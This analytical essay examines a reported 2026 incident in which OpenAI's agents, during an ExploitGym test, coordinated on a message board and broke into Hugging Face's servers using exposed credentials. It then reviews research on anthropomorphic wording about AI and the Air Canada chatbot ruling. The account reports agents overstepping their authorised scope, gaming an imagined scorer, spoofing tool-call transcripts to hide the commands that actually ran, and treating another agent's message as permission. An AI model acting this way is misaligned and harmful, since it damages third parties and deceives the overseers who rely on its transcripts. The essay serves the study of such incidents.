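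OpenAI describes its own part in slightly different words in two documents from the same day. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, a wording quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that the same signals "should have" done so, and so admits a fault, which it does not do by writing "could have".

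### The intrusion and its discovery

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one of them, which later used the name PHASEONE10841, concluded that the flaw in its task could not lead to the flag. It found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

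The agents soon worked out from public material how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But some had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent obtained its flag through the intended flaw. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag. In their chains of thought, the agents wrote as if a scorer would read their transcripts, and hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it.

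This search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they looked for records of earlier test runs that might reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board. Early the next day the same agent obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, agents had run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They had also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

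Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, of which about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI hasn't published the exact number it launched, but if it was 20,000, only 6 percent used the board. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Taking part was much more closely associated with being on the board than with being a run of the same model. The board may not have been the cause in every case, since agents with hard tasks and large budgets were also more likely to find it.

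Most of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. By OpenAI's count, these made up 22 percent of all tasks (198 of 898) but 93 percent of those discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47). Many of the unsolved tasks may be impossible, but the lack of a solution doesn't prove it. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22 percent that went unsolved, perhaps because OpenAI's scoring also accepted flags that agents had obtained in other ways.

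At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing where it had come from. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

Meanwhile, agents had been breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. An alert there on 19 July led staff to stop the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

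### What people set up and what the model's output selected

| | In the July test |
|---|---|
| People configured | Separate sandboxes, a shared package store with internet access, large budgets, no production classifiers or chain-of-thought monitors, and a model trained to persist and to work with other agents |
| People instructed | Retrieve a flag from one target program by using one specified flaw |
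| The model's output selected | The request for help, the use of exposed credentials, Hugging Face as a target, the commands and, in a few runs, a refusal to take part |
| The harness and other software executed | Commands in the sandboxes, requests that Artifactory passed to the internet, and commands that ran on Hugging Face's servers |
| Nobody intended | Tasks without a solution, messages between separate runs, internet access and the intrusion |

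The first and last rows overlap because OpenAI had set up some of these things unintentionally. It had also accidentally rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time from there and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the intrusion.

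The fourth row also needs a qualification, because some agents altered the software that carries out tool calls so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined, always as a small experiment. In one case, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but it immediately returned "SPOOFTEST". Newport's description of a harness that dutifully executes the model's plans doesn't fit these runs well, because the model's earlier output had changed how the system executed its later output.

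### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards in May and most of the break-in at OpenAI itself. The parties agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the test. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

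OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited direct quotations from chains of thought to thirty. The report paraphrases other passages. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

A more serious limit is that the investigators had no access to the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and reported that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They could therefore read what the agents had written but couldn't run the model again with different instructions, as the tests for goals described earlier require.

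The three investigators couldn't read over a thousand enormous transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the agents. Sol made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators ordered a second review, which suggested that the first summary may have been too harsh because other agents had approved the submission.

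The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They worry that its summaries made the agents look less deceptive and better coordinated than they were. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore less reassuring, and the more impressive stories of teamwork may be exaggerated.

### "Motive"

The first accounts gave the agents a simple motive. Willison (2026) wrote on 22 July that the model broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test "by stealing the answers". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models read ExploitGym's answer key. OpenAI's technical report still describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

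They had Sol sort the chains of thought of 100 agents by their reasons for joining the attack. All 100 had joined during the hour when the most agents did, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason found in the chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
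| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol judged that about 60 of the agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 mainly because of solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these judgments carefully, and they found the two reasons hard to separate. An agent might look for records of other runs to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. The early accounts therefore had some basis, but they were incomplete.

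All these counts come from sentences that the agents generated at about the time they joined. As the experiments on chains of thought showed, such a sentence may not describe what produced the next command. The agents' behaviour is better evidence. They already had the correct flags, so a need for answers can't explain why they carried on for days. The real scoring system can't explain it either, because it would have accepted those flags. If we suppose that the agents believed there was a second check and had the goal of passing it, we can predict most of what they did.

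Dennett's intentional stance works well here, because a false belief predicts the behaviour better than the facts do. That doesn't settle what the belief consisted of, which may have been only text about the paper that agents had read and repeated to each other on the board. A useful experiment would be to tell new copies of the model that the flag alone is enough. If they submitted it and stopped, that would support the investigators' account of the motive. If they kept attacking other systems, something else must have been driving them, perhaps a habit of probing that training had reinforced.

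### "Collaboration"

The evidence for collaboration is stronger, if the word means dividing up work and exchanging results. Agents answered each other by name and sent files in thousands of pieces that others reassembled. When PHASEONE10841 was running low on budget, it passed its notes to an agent that had the same task and more budget left. That agent posted hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. In another case, an agent found that a file another agent maintained had disappeared. It announced a countdown so that others could object, then uploaded its own copy.

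Some results required more than one agent. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so the agent can't observe how the scorer treats that answer. A few agents left behind scripts that posted to the board when the scorer started, passing information to agents that were still running.

The investigators also write of "altruism" and of agents that helped their "peers". The word "peers" comes from the chains of thought, in which agents refer to a "collective" and to helping it at no benefit to themselves. It is less clear that anything like loyalty was involved. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes that this habit carried over to places where the tool was missing. One could call the result altruistic in the sense that an agent used its budget on other agents' tasks, but this leaves open whether it cared about the other agents.

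Runs of the same model can also appear coordinated when they are only similar. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first. Some hours after that, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and copied the idea, as its chain of thought shows. Only the third agent learned from another, but someone who just counted mailboxes would have taken all three for a spreading custom, and might have thought they supported the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's phrase "secret AI civilizations".

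The teamwork was also often poor. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that its work had been overwritten despite its request to wait. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much this coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

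### "Sacrifice"

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their runs or make them lose their tasks. Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments". A shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), uses the word "sacrificial" in quotation marks. The agents' messages include "sacrifice" and "permadeath", a video game term for a character's permanent death.

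An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take part in one of these experiments and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A couldn't pass its own task anyway and that the result could help hundreds of others. KAM1196A's chain of thought sets a "gut" feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, mentions fairness, and ends with a decision to go ahead. The investigators couldn't confirm whether it did.

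To sacrifice is to give up something valuable for the sake of something else. These agents gave up at most the chance of a passing score. Many had already seen the correct flag and treated this as disqualifying, and one estimated that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". By that estimate it was giving up very little, though it may have been giving up more, since OpenAI's scoring would have accepted the flag.

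For an agent, "permadeath" meant that one run would stop early while the same weights continued in thousands of others, so it was unlike a person's death. The vocabulary could easily come from the many stories in the training text about volunteers who give their lives for a group. The sentence "Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their runs, after other agents had asked them to" describes what the investigators observed. It also makes clear that a message from one agent could lead another to abandon its assigned task, which should worry anyone who runs many agents at once.

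OpenAI uses such language more freely. Its blog post describes an agent that objected, in its chain of thought, to harming a system outside the test. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI writes that the first agent "forgot its initial qualms" and continued, but the later line it quotes treats the "GO" as authorisation. The objection may still have been in the model's input, in which case the agent had forgotten nothing. Mistaking another agent's message for permission needs a different remedy from a lapse of memory. OpenAI plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

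### "Went rogue"

In July the BBC ran a headline that OpenAI "says its AI went rogue", as quoted by Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI doesn't use the word "rogue" in its August blog post, but it does refer to dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Salvaggio argues in Cybernetic Forests that three of OpenAI's decisions explain the event better, and he describes the result as "Less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" The company turned off the safety mechanisms because the test was meant to show how far the models could go. It gave them tasks with no answer and no way to quit. It also left them access to a package store that could reach the internet on their behalf. He writes that a company that trains a model to find weaknesses in software should expect it to find them and prepare for that.

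The sandboxes and network controls were in place, and security tools raised alerts in June and July, so Salvaggio overstates the case in writing that OpenAI turned off "all" the safety mechanisms and didn't monitor the model. The agents could also end their runs by submitting an answer, but they had no way of stopping that counted as a good result. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task.

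OpenAI's own figures support his main point, though. In preliminary experiments, using OpenAI's production harness and standing instructions reduced the rate at which a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The company also estimates that its chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if they had been running.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had answered this kind of argument a month earlier, in a July post published before either report came out. He accepts that OpenAI had removed some guardrails and may have built the test environment badly, and that in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told, but he adds, "that's how misalignment was always going to work!" Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its makers intended. Alexander's example is an old thought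 experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible follows that instruction by converting the whole world into paperclips.

In Alexander's explanation, a model that has learned only to predict text will mostly imitate people, but companies then train it to succeed at tasks, which gives it goals based on success. He says the AI comes to "want" (his quotation marks) to complete the task in front of it, repeat what has worked before and gain generally useful abilities. The later finding that probing increased during training fits this account. It also fits Salvaggio's, since OpenAI designed the training.

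The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Alexander had assumed that the instructions just didn't mention breaking into other companies. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". The agents were therefore doing something their instructions had excluded, which makes this a clearer case of misalignment than the paperclip story.

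In the same post he asked whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. The investigators found an incident that partly answers this. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first one dropped the idea. The agent that objected had itself found the stolen credentials and been the first to get data out of a Hugging Face server. A single veto doesn't show what other agents would have done, but it doesn't fit the idea of a system that will use any means.

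Most of the two writers' claims are compatible. OpenAI's choices made the intrusion possible, no person ordered it, and the agents used means the company had ruled out. A factory owner can likewise be at fault for removing a guard from a machine that also has a design defect.

Salvaggio and Alexander disagree about whether the word "goal" describes something in the system. Salvaggio argues that an agent finds its way by generating language, and that attributing a mind to it makes the machine seem more frightening than it is. Alexander thinks training has put goals there, which will matter more as models improve. The two views lead to different expectations. If the settings explain nearly all of the behaviour, restoring the safeguards should nearly eliminate it. If training has also produced a general drive to succeed, some of the behaviour should remain and appear in new forms. A hundredfold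 reduction is compatible with either view. If 30 percent of runs had compromised outside systems before, 0.3 percent would still do so afterwards, or 30 runs in every 10,000.

The phrase "went rogue" combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

| What "went rogue" may suggest | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| The agents did something outside their instructions | Well supported; many chains of thought acknowledge it |
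| They got round technical controls | Well supported, at OpenAI and at Hugging Face |
| They were trying to escape human control | Weakly supported; most concealment was aimed at the scorer or at automated security checks |
| The AI turned against its makers as one | Contradicted; most agents were not involved, and a few refused |
| Nobody else was responsible | Contradicted by OpenAI's own account |

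On the third claim, the investigators found only a few weak examples of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. Between three and six agents considered alerting someone, but none did. One agent's explanation for carrying on was "task impossible, peers doing it", which sounds more like going along with widespread cheating than rebelling.

The headline "OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company during a test" would be about as short as the BBC's, and it would make clear whose agents they were without suggesting that they rebelled. "Broke into" here means that a system used stolen credentials to run commands on another company's servers. Someone who thinks only people can break into things would have to suggest another term for that.

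Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, which refused because the logs contained attack commands. The team then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander notes that the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared posts crediting GLM-5.2 with a "heroic stand". Hugging Face's business benefits when open-weight models look good. According to Alexander, GLM-5.2 did not defend against the attack. It analysed the logs afterwards, explained some of the technical details and failed to identify the culprit.

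## How AI is described in print, and what the wording does to readers

Salvaggio objects to "rogue" because he thinks it hides a company's decisions, and Molloy calls headlines about Grok's apology a gift to technology companies. Both are predicting how wording affects readers. Other critics predict that human-like wording makes people trust AI too much, or fear it too much. Researchers have tested some of these predictions by giving people different descriptions of AI and comparing their answers. They have also tried to measure how common human-like wording is, but the results depend heavily on what they count.

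### Scoring a sentence

English speakers normally call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) uses this habit to measure how much a sentence treats a technology as human. The software removes the technology's name from the sentence, and a small language model trained to fill in blanks estimates the probability of each word that could go there. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the human pronouns' combined probability to that of the non-human pronouns.

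One sentence in their collection is about a system that receives computing jobs and "must decide whether to admit it or reject it". With the system's name removed, the sentence begins "When a job arrives, ___ must decide". If human pronouns have a combined probability of 0.30 of filling the blank and non-human ones 0.10 (invented numbers), the score is ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 1.1. A score of 0 means both are equally likely. For "We tested ___ on 400 jobs," the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.20, which gives −3.0. The score depends on what people usually write before "must decide", whether or not this system decides anything.

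Two of the researchers checked the measure by labelling 400 sentences as anthropomorphic or not without seeing the scores. The sentences they labelled anthropomorphic were more likely to have above-average scores. The team then scored about 602,000 abstracts of papers in computer science and statistics, 55,000 in computational linguistics, and 13,700 news headlines that cited papers from the first group.

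These results are dated, since the first collection ends in September 2023. From 2007, scores rose in both sets of abstracts, and papers about language models scored higher than others. Headlines scored higher than abstracts but showed no significant rise. The scores in the abstracts started low. In a random sample of sentences, the average score was −3.28, so a non-human pronoun was typically about 27 times as likely as a human one.

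### Newer counts, and why they disagree

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applies a simpler version of the measure to later papers. It counts an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence about a technology scores above zero. The share of such abstracts rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent.

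Shardlow, Williams and colleagues annotated texts for *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* and got much higher figures. They found some anthropomorphic description of AI in 74 percent of one year's abstracts from a leading computational linguistics conference and in 88 percent of news articles from the same period.

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University reached what looks like the opposite conclusion when they studied how often news writers use mental verbs, such as "learns" or "knows", with AI as the subject. According to a January 2026 report by News From The States, they were surprised to find that writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. In context, even "learns" did not always mean that the writer was treating AI as a person.

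Both findings can be true, because one concerns whole articles and the other concerns individual uses of a verb. Suppose 7 percent of sentences about AI are anthropomorphic. If these are scattered at random, an article with 30 sentences about AI has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.93³⁰) of containing at least one. A critic could then report that nearly nine in ten such articles humanise AI, while a defender could report from the same data that 93 percent of the sentences about AI don't.

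They may also disagree about which sentences count. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie, in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), give "AI systems need more and more power every year" as an example of wording that treats a system as an agent. But people also say that a car needs petrol, and nobody takes this to mean that the car wants it. If wording is judged in context, as Mackiewicz and Aune do, "need" in the AI example would probably not count as human-like.

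### What a count misses

Cheng and colleagues' examples of high-scoring sentences appear to include one stating that large language models "don't actually think". The writer was rejecting the human comparison, but the word "think" still makes a human subject likely. Irony and quotation cause the same difficulty. A reporter who puts "panicked" in quotation marks to show that Replit's agent generated the word is more careful than one who adopts it, but both uses count the same in a tally of verbs.

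Some words also have established technical senses. Engineers "fool" an image classifier when they make it produce the wrong label, and a model "learns" when its weights are adjusted. Cheng and colleagues found that both verbs are typical of high-scoring sentences in research papers. The scoring model was itself trained on text containing many human metaphors for machines, so Cheng and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

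Lists of mental verbs miss some of the wording that people argue about most, such as "escaped" and "went rogue", which don't describe thinking or feeling. A writer can also leave out the company without using human-like wording. For example, "A database disappeared during a code freeze" attributes nothing to the software, but it also doesn't mention that Replit had given the software access to live data. If the worry is that readers won't find out who set up a system, it would be better to count how often articles name the person or company responsible for the setup.

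Publications also print human-like language when they quote what models generate about themselves. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, sorted 395 outputs from 50 news stories, social media posts and other sources into 19 types of expression. One type suggests vulnerability, as in Bing Chat's "Please don't hate me", which appeared in *The New York Times*. Another compares the system with humans, and can include statements that it is not human.

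Some of the outputs they collected sound impersonal at first. Bing Chat once generated a refusal to discuss "my opinions or my rules", which implies that it has opinions. The taxonomy can't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked for outputs that people had called human-like or harmful and stopped when they found no new types. But it is useful for editing, because a journalist could avoid every mental verb and still print a model's plea for sympathy, as many did with Grok's "apology".

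### Trust in a product

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large experiment on such descriptions, with 954 participants. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two drone systems, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one with human-like wording and one without. Each participant read the human-like pitch for one product in a pair and the plain pitch for the other, then chose which product they would be more likely to trust.

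People chose the product with the human-like pitch in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51.0 percent. When asked instead which product would give its users better output, they chose it in 50.9 percent of cases. If we treat the choices as independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so any general effect on this kind of choice is small.

Opposite effects for different products could still cancel out in the average. People favoured the human-like pitch for the personal assistants in about 56 percent of choices, and favoured it again in a second study that used a different kind of human-like wording. For the drones, they favoured the plain pitch in the first study (57 percent) but not in the second. With eight pairs, the chance that at least one will look significant by luck alone is about one in three, so only the repeated result deserves much weight. It suggests that the type of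 product matters more than the type of metaphor.

The experiment measured a preference between two unfamiliar products after a few seconds of reading. It can't show whether people would rely on a human-sounding product for too long or check its answers too rarely. Many participants wrote that they distrusted both products and had picked the one that could do less harm. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy that also found no overall effect on judgments of AI products.

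### Credit and blame

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and announced that an artificial intelligence had created it. The money went to the French art collective that had put it up for sale, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a teenage programmer whose published code the collective had apparently reused.

This case led Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, to test whether the way an AI system is described changes how people divide the credit. About 320 people read a story about a similar artwork. One version described the AI as a tool used by an artist, and the other described it as a kind of artist. Participants rated how responsible each party was and divided $400,000 among the humans, as a prize or a fine. The table shows the effect of describing the AI as a kind of artist rather than a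 tool, in standard deviations calculated from the reported statistics, assuming the two groups were equal in size.

| Party | Change in responsibility | Change in money |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | +0.29 | Not asked |
| The technologist who created the learning algorithm | +0.35 | +0.49 |
| The artist who used it | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| The curator who chose the picture | No clear change | No clear change |
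| The people whose work supplied the training data | No clear change | No clear change |

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.0004 for the first row, but the reported statistic gives about 0.005 on a one-sided test. The effect remains significant.)

Calling the AI an agent reduced the responsibility assigned to the person who used it but increased the responsibility assigned to the person who built it. These results support only half of the usual claim that such wording excuses the people behind an AI. If the same pattern held in the Replit case, describing the agent as an independent actor would make Lemkin seem less responsible and Replit more so. However, the results come from a story about an artwork, which is weak evidence of how people would assign responsibility for a deleted database.

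The two stories also differed in the events they described. In the agent version, the AI acted independently, while in the tool version a human manipulated it. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the behaviour or the language changed readers' judgements. Readers have good reason to assign less responsibility to an artist who did less.

Hou and colleagues kept the facts much closer between versions. Between January and May 2026, they had Americans read seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about either language models or the recommendation systems used by shops and streaming services, with either human-like or plain wording. The human-like version of one article states that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". Of the 815 people in the final sample, 366 read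 human-like versions, 352 read plain ones, and 97 read articles warning of catastrophe.

Before and after reading the articles, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The wording of the articles had no substantial effect on these rankings. Hou and colleagues based this on Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit the hypothesis that wording has an effect and the hypothesis that it doesn't. A Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that there is no effect, whereas a non-significant result in a conventional test may only mean that the sample was too small.

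With groups of this size, a conventional test would also have had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so an effect as large as Epstein's would probably have shown up. The null result is more striking for recommendation systems, because readers of the plain version repeatedly saw companies named as the ones using these systems to influence people, yet this did not noticeably change whom they held responsible.

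Hou and colleagues varied the wording of background articles, but everyone read the same descriptions of the harmful incidents. Their result shows that human-like wording in a general article has little effect on later judgments. It doesn't show whether readers would judge OpenAI differently after the headline "OpenAI's AI went rogue" than after "OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test."

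Other recent work examines whom or what people blame when the events in a story already present an AI as choosing its own methods. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including causation and blame. The researchers did not vary the wording, so the experiment does not show how different wording would affect these judgments. The story also involved only the user and the AI, so participants could not blame the company that made the AI. Some of the blame they gave the AI may have been meant for that company.

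*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a way to test whether the blame people assign to an AI system really belongs to the company that deployed it. Mock jurors divide the fault for an accident or loss among several parties, including the AI system, and then divide it again without the AI. Suppose a juror first gives 50 percent to the company, 20 to the user, 15 to the victim and 15 to the AI. If the AI's share was really the company's, the company should now get 65 percent. If it gets only 57, the other 8 points have gone to the user and the victim, which the researchers call "blame leakage". One participant who had given the AI 15 percent explained the second division by writing that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility".

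Leakage of this kind would give a company a way to benefit when people blame a machine. To connect it with wording, researchers would have to show that human-like descriptions lead people to initially assign the AI a larger share of the blame, and that this share doesn't then shift back to the company.

### Belief in a mind

People can believe that a system has intentions without trusting it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, measured such beliefs separately from trust. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, based on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Participants then rated to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions,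 remembering things and feeling tired.

People who watched the companion video attributed more of these capacities to language models than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos had little effect on these beliefs compared with no video, although they did affect other attitudes, such as trust. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed smaller ones.

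Nine months later, a second study with 604 people confirmed the effect of the companion video. In the same study, people who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on a model's self-contradictory answers when looking up facts. Explaining how a model works made people more careful in at least one situation, without reducing their belief that the model has a mind.

The videos had the same narrator, similar graphics and the same introduction. But in the companion video, the narrator told viewers that language models could be social partners with intentions, so it isn't surprising that some believed it. That claim is stronger than a reporter's phrase "the model decided", so the result doesn't establish that a few mental verbs have the same effect. Epstein and colleagues did find that their agent story raised ratings of the AI's human-likeness by about 0.3 standard deviations,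 but that story also described different behaviour.

### Perceived risk

Hou and colleagues asked participants whether people might lose control of AI, for instance by becoming unable to turn off advanced systems. They also asked whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. Human-like wording had no substantial effect on any of the answers. Articles with open warnings of catastrophe did change people's views, which shows that the questionnaire could detect a change after one sitting.

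Readers of the alarming articles also used more human-like language when they later described a chatbot conversation in their own words. So if a study of texts finds many mental verbs in articles that make AI sound dangerous, the verbs may not be causing the alarm. Alarm may lead writers to use those verbs, or the events they report may explain both.

### Excuses, exaggeration and understanding

Claims about human-like wording go well beyond these experiments. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) group 21 concerns about treating AI as human under five headings, from mistaken beliefs to effects on institutions. They suggest that grammar can contribute to treating AI as human, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts ChatGPT in the position of a speaker. They add that this might strengthen an existing tendency rather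 than cause it.

Bender and Inie write, less cautiously, that human-like language "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". Both had worked on the 2024 experiment, which found no overall increase in trust. They could fairly reply that a choice between imaginary products is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every day, but their claim would still lack support from the one experiment they ran to test it. They also argue that such wording obscures the people who build and use these systems, which is closer to Salvaggio's and Molloy's complaint.

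The evidence on whether human-like wording excuses companies is mixed and indirect. Epstein and colleagues found that it moved responsibility from the user to the builder, but the stories they compared also differed in content. Hou and colleagues found no substantial change after background reading. None of the experiments described here varied the wording of a real incident report and asked readers how much they blamed the company. They also did not test what regulators or investors do after reading such a report, which may matter more to a company than the average reader's opinion.

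Cheng and colleagues warn that such wording can lead to "overblown fears". Researchers who tested this more directly found little or no effect from a single reading of neutral articles. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure over years might still have an effect. That would be hard to test, because almost everyone in the comparison group has already read a lot about machines that think. The words "escaped" and "went rogue" may also affect readers more than "think" and "decide", since they suggest a threat as well as a mind.

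The main argument for human-like wording is that it helps people who know little about computers to understand them. Cheng and colleagues mention this benefit, while Bender and Inie reply that metaphors can create a mere impression of understanding. Hou and colleagues' study provides some evidence, although the researchers did not design their comprehension test to compare the two kinds of wording. They excluded readers who answered fewer than seven of the nine questions correctly. Of the 200 people who read about language models in human-like terms, 175 passed, compared with 162 of the 200 who read the plain version. For recommendation systems, the numbers were 191 and 190. The difference of 6.5 percentage points for language models could easily be chance.

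Researchers could easily test how wording affects readers' views of the Hugging Face intrusion. They could write two versions of an account that differ only in their verbs and headline, so that the agents either "went rogue and escaped" or "ran commands on another company's servers". They could then ask readers separate questions about whether the system has intentions, how competent it is, how much OpenAI is to blame and how dangerous such systems are. A few factual questions, such as whether the weights left OpenAI's computers, would show which version readers understood better. The researchers would need about 400 readers for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

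## How statutes and courts assign what an AI system did

The experiments on blame measured whom readers hold responsible after reading a story, but a court has to decide who pays. This gives defendants a reason to say that the AI did it. So far this has helped them very little, because a defendant can be liable whether or not the AI counts as having acted. If a hotel receptionist quotes a guest the wrong price, the receptionist clearly acted, but the hotel may still have to bear the loss.

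### The Air Canada chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the family. According to an answer from its chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused it. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

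Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers summarized the argument in his own words, writing that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

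Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. To avoid liability, Air Canada would have needed to show that the chatbot was more like an independent business giving its own advice.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been negligent in making it, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had cost Moffatt money. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. He called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

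He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. From the individual fares and taxes it lists, the damages should have been $670.88.)

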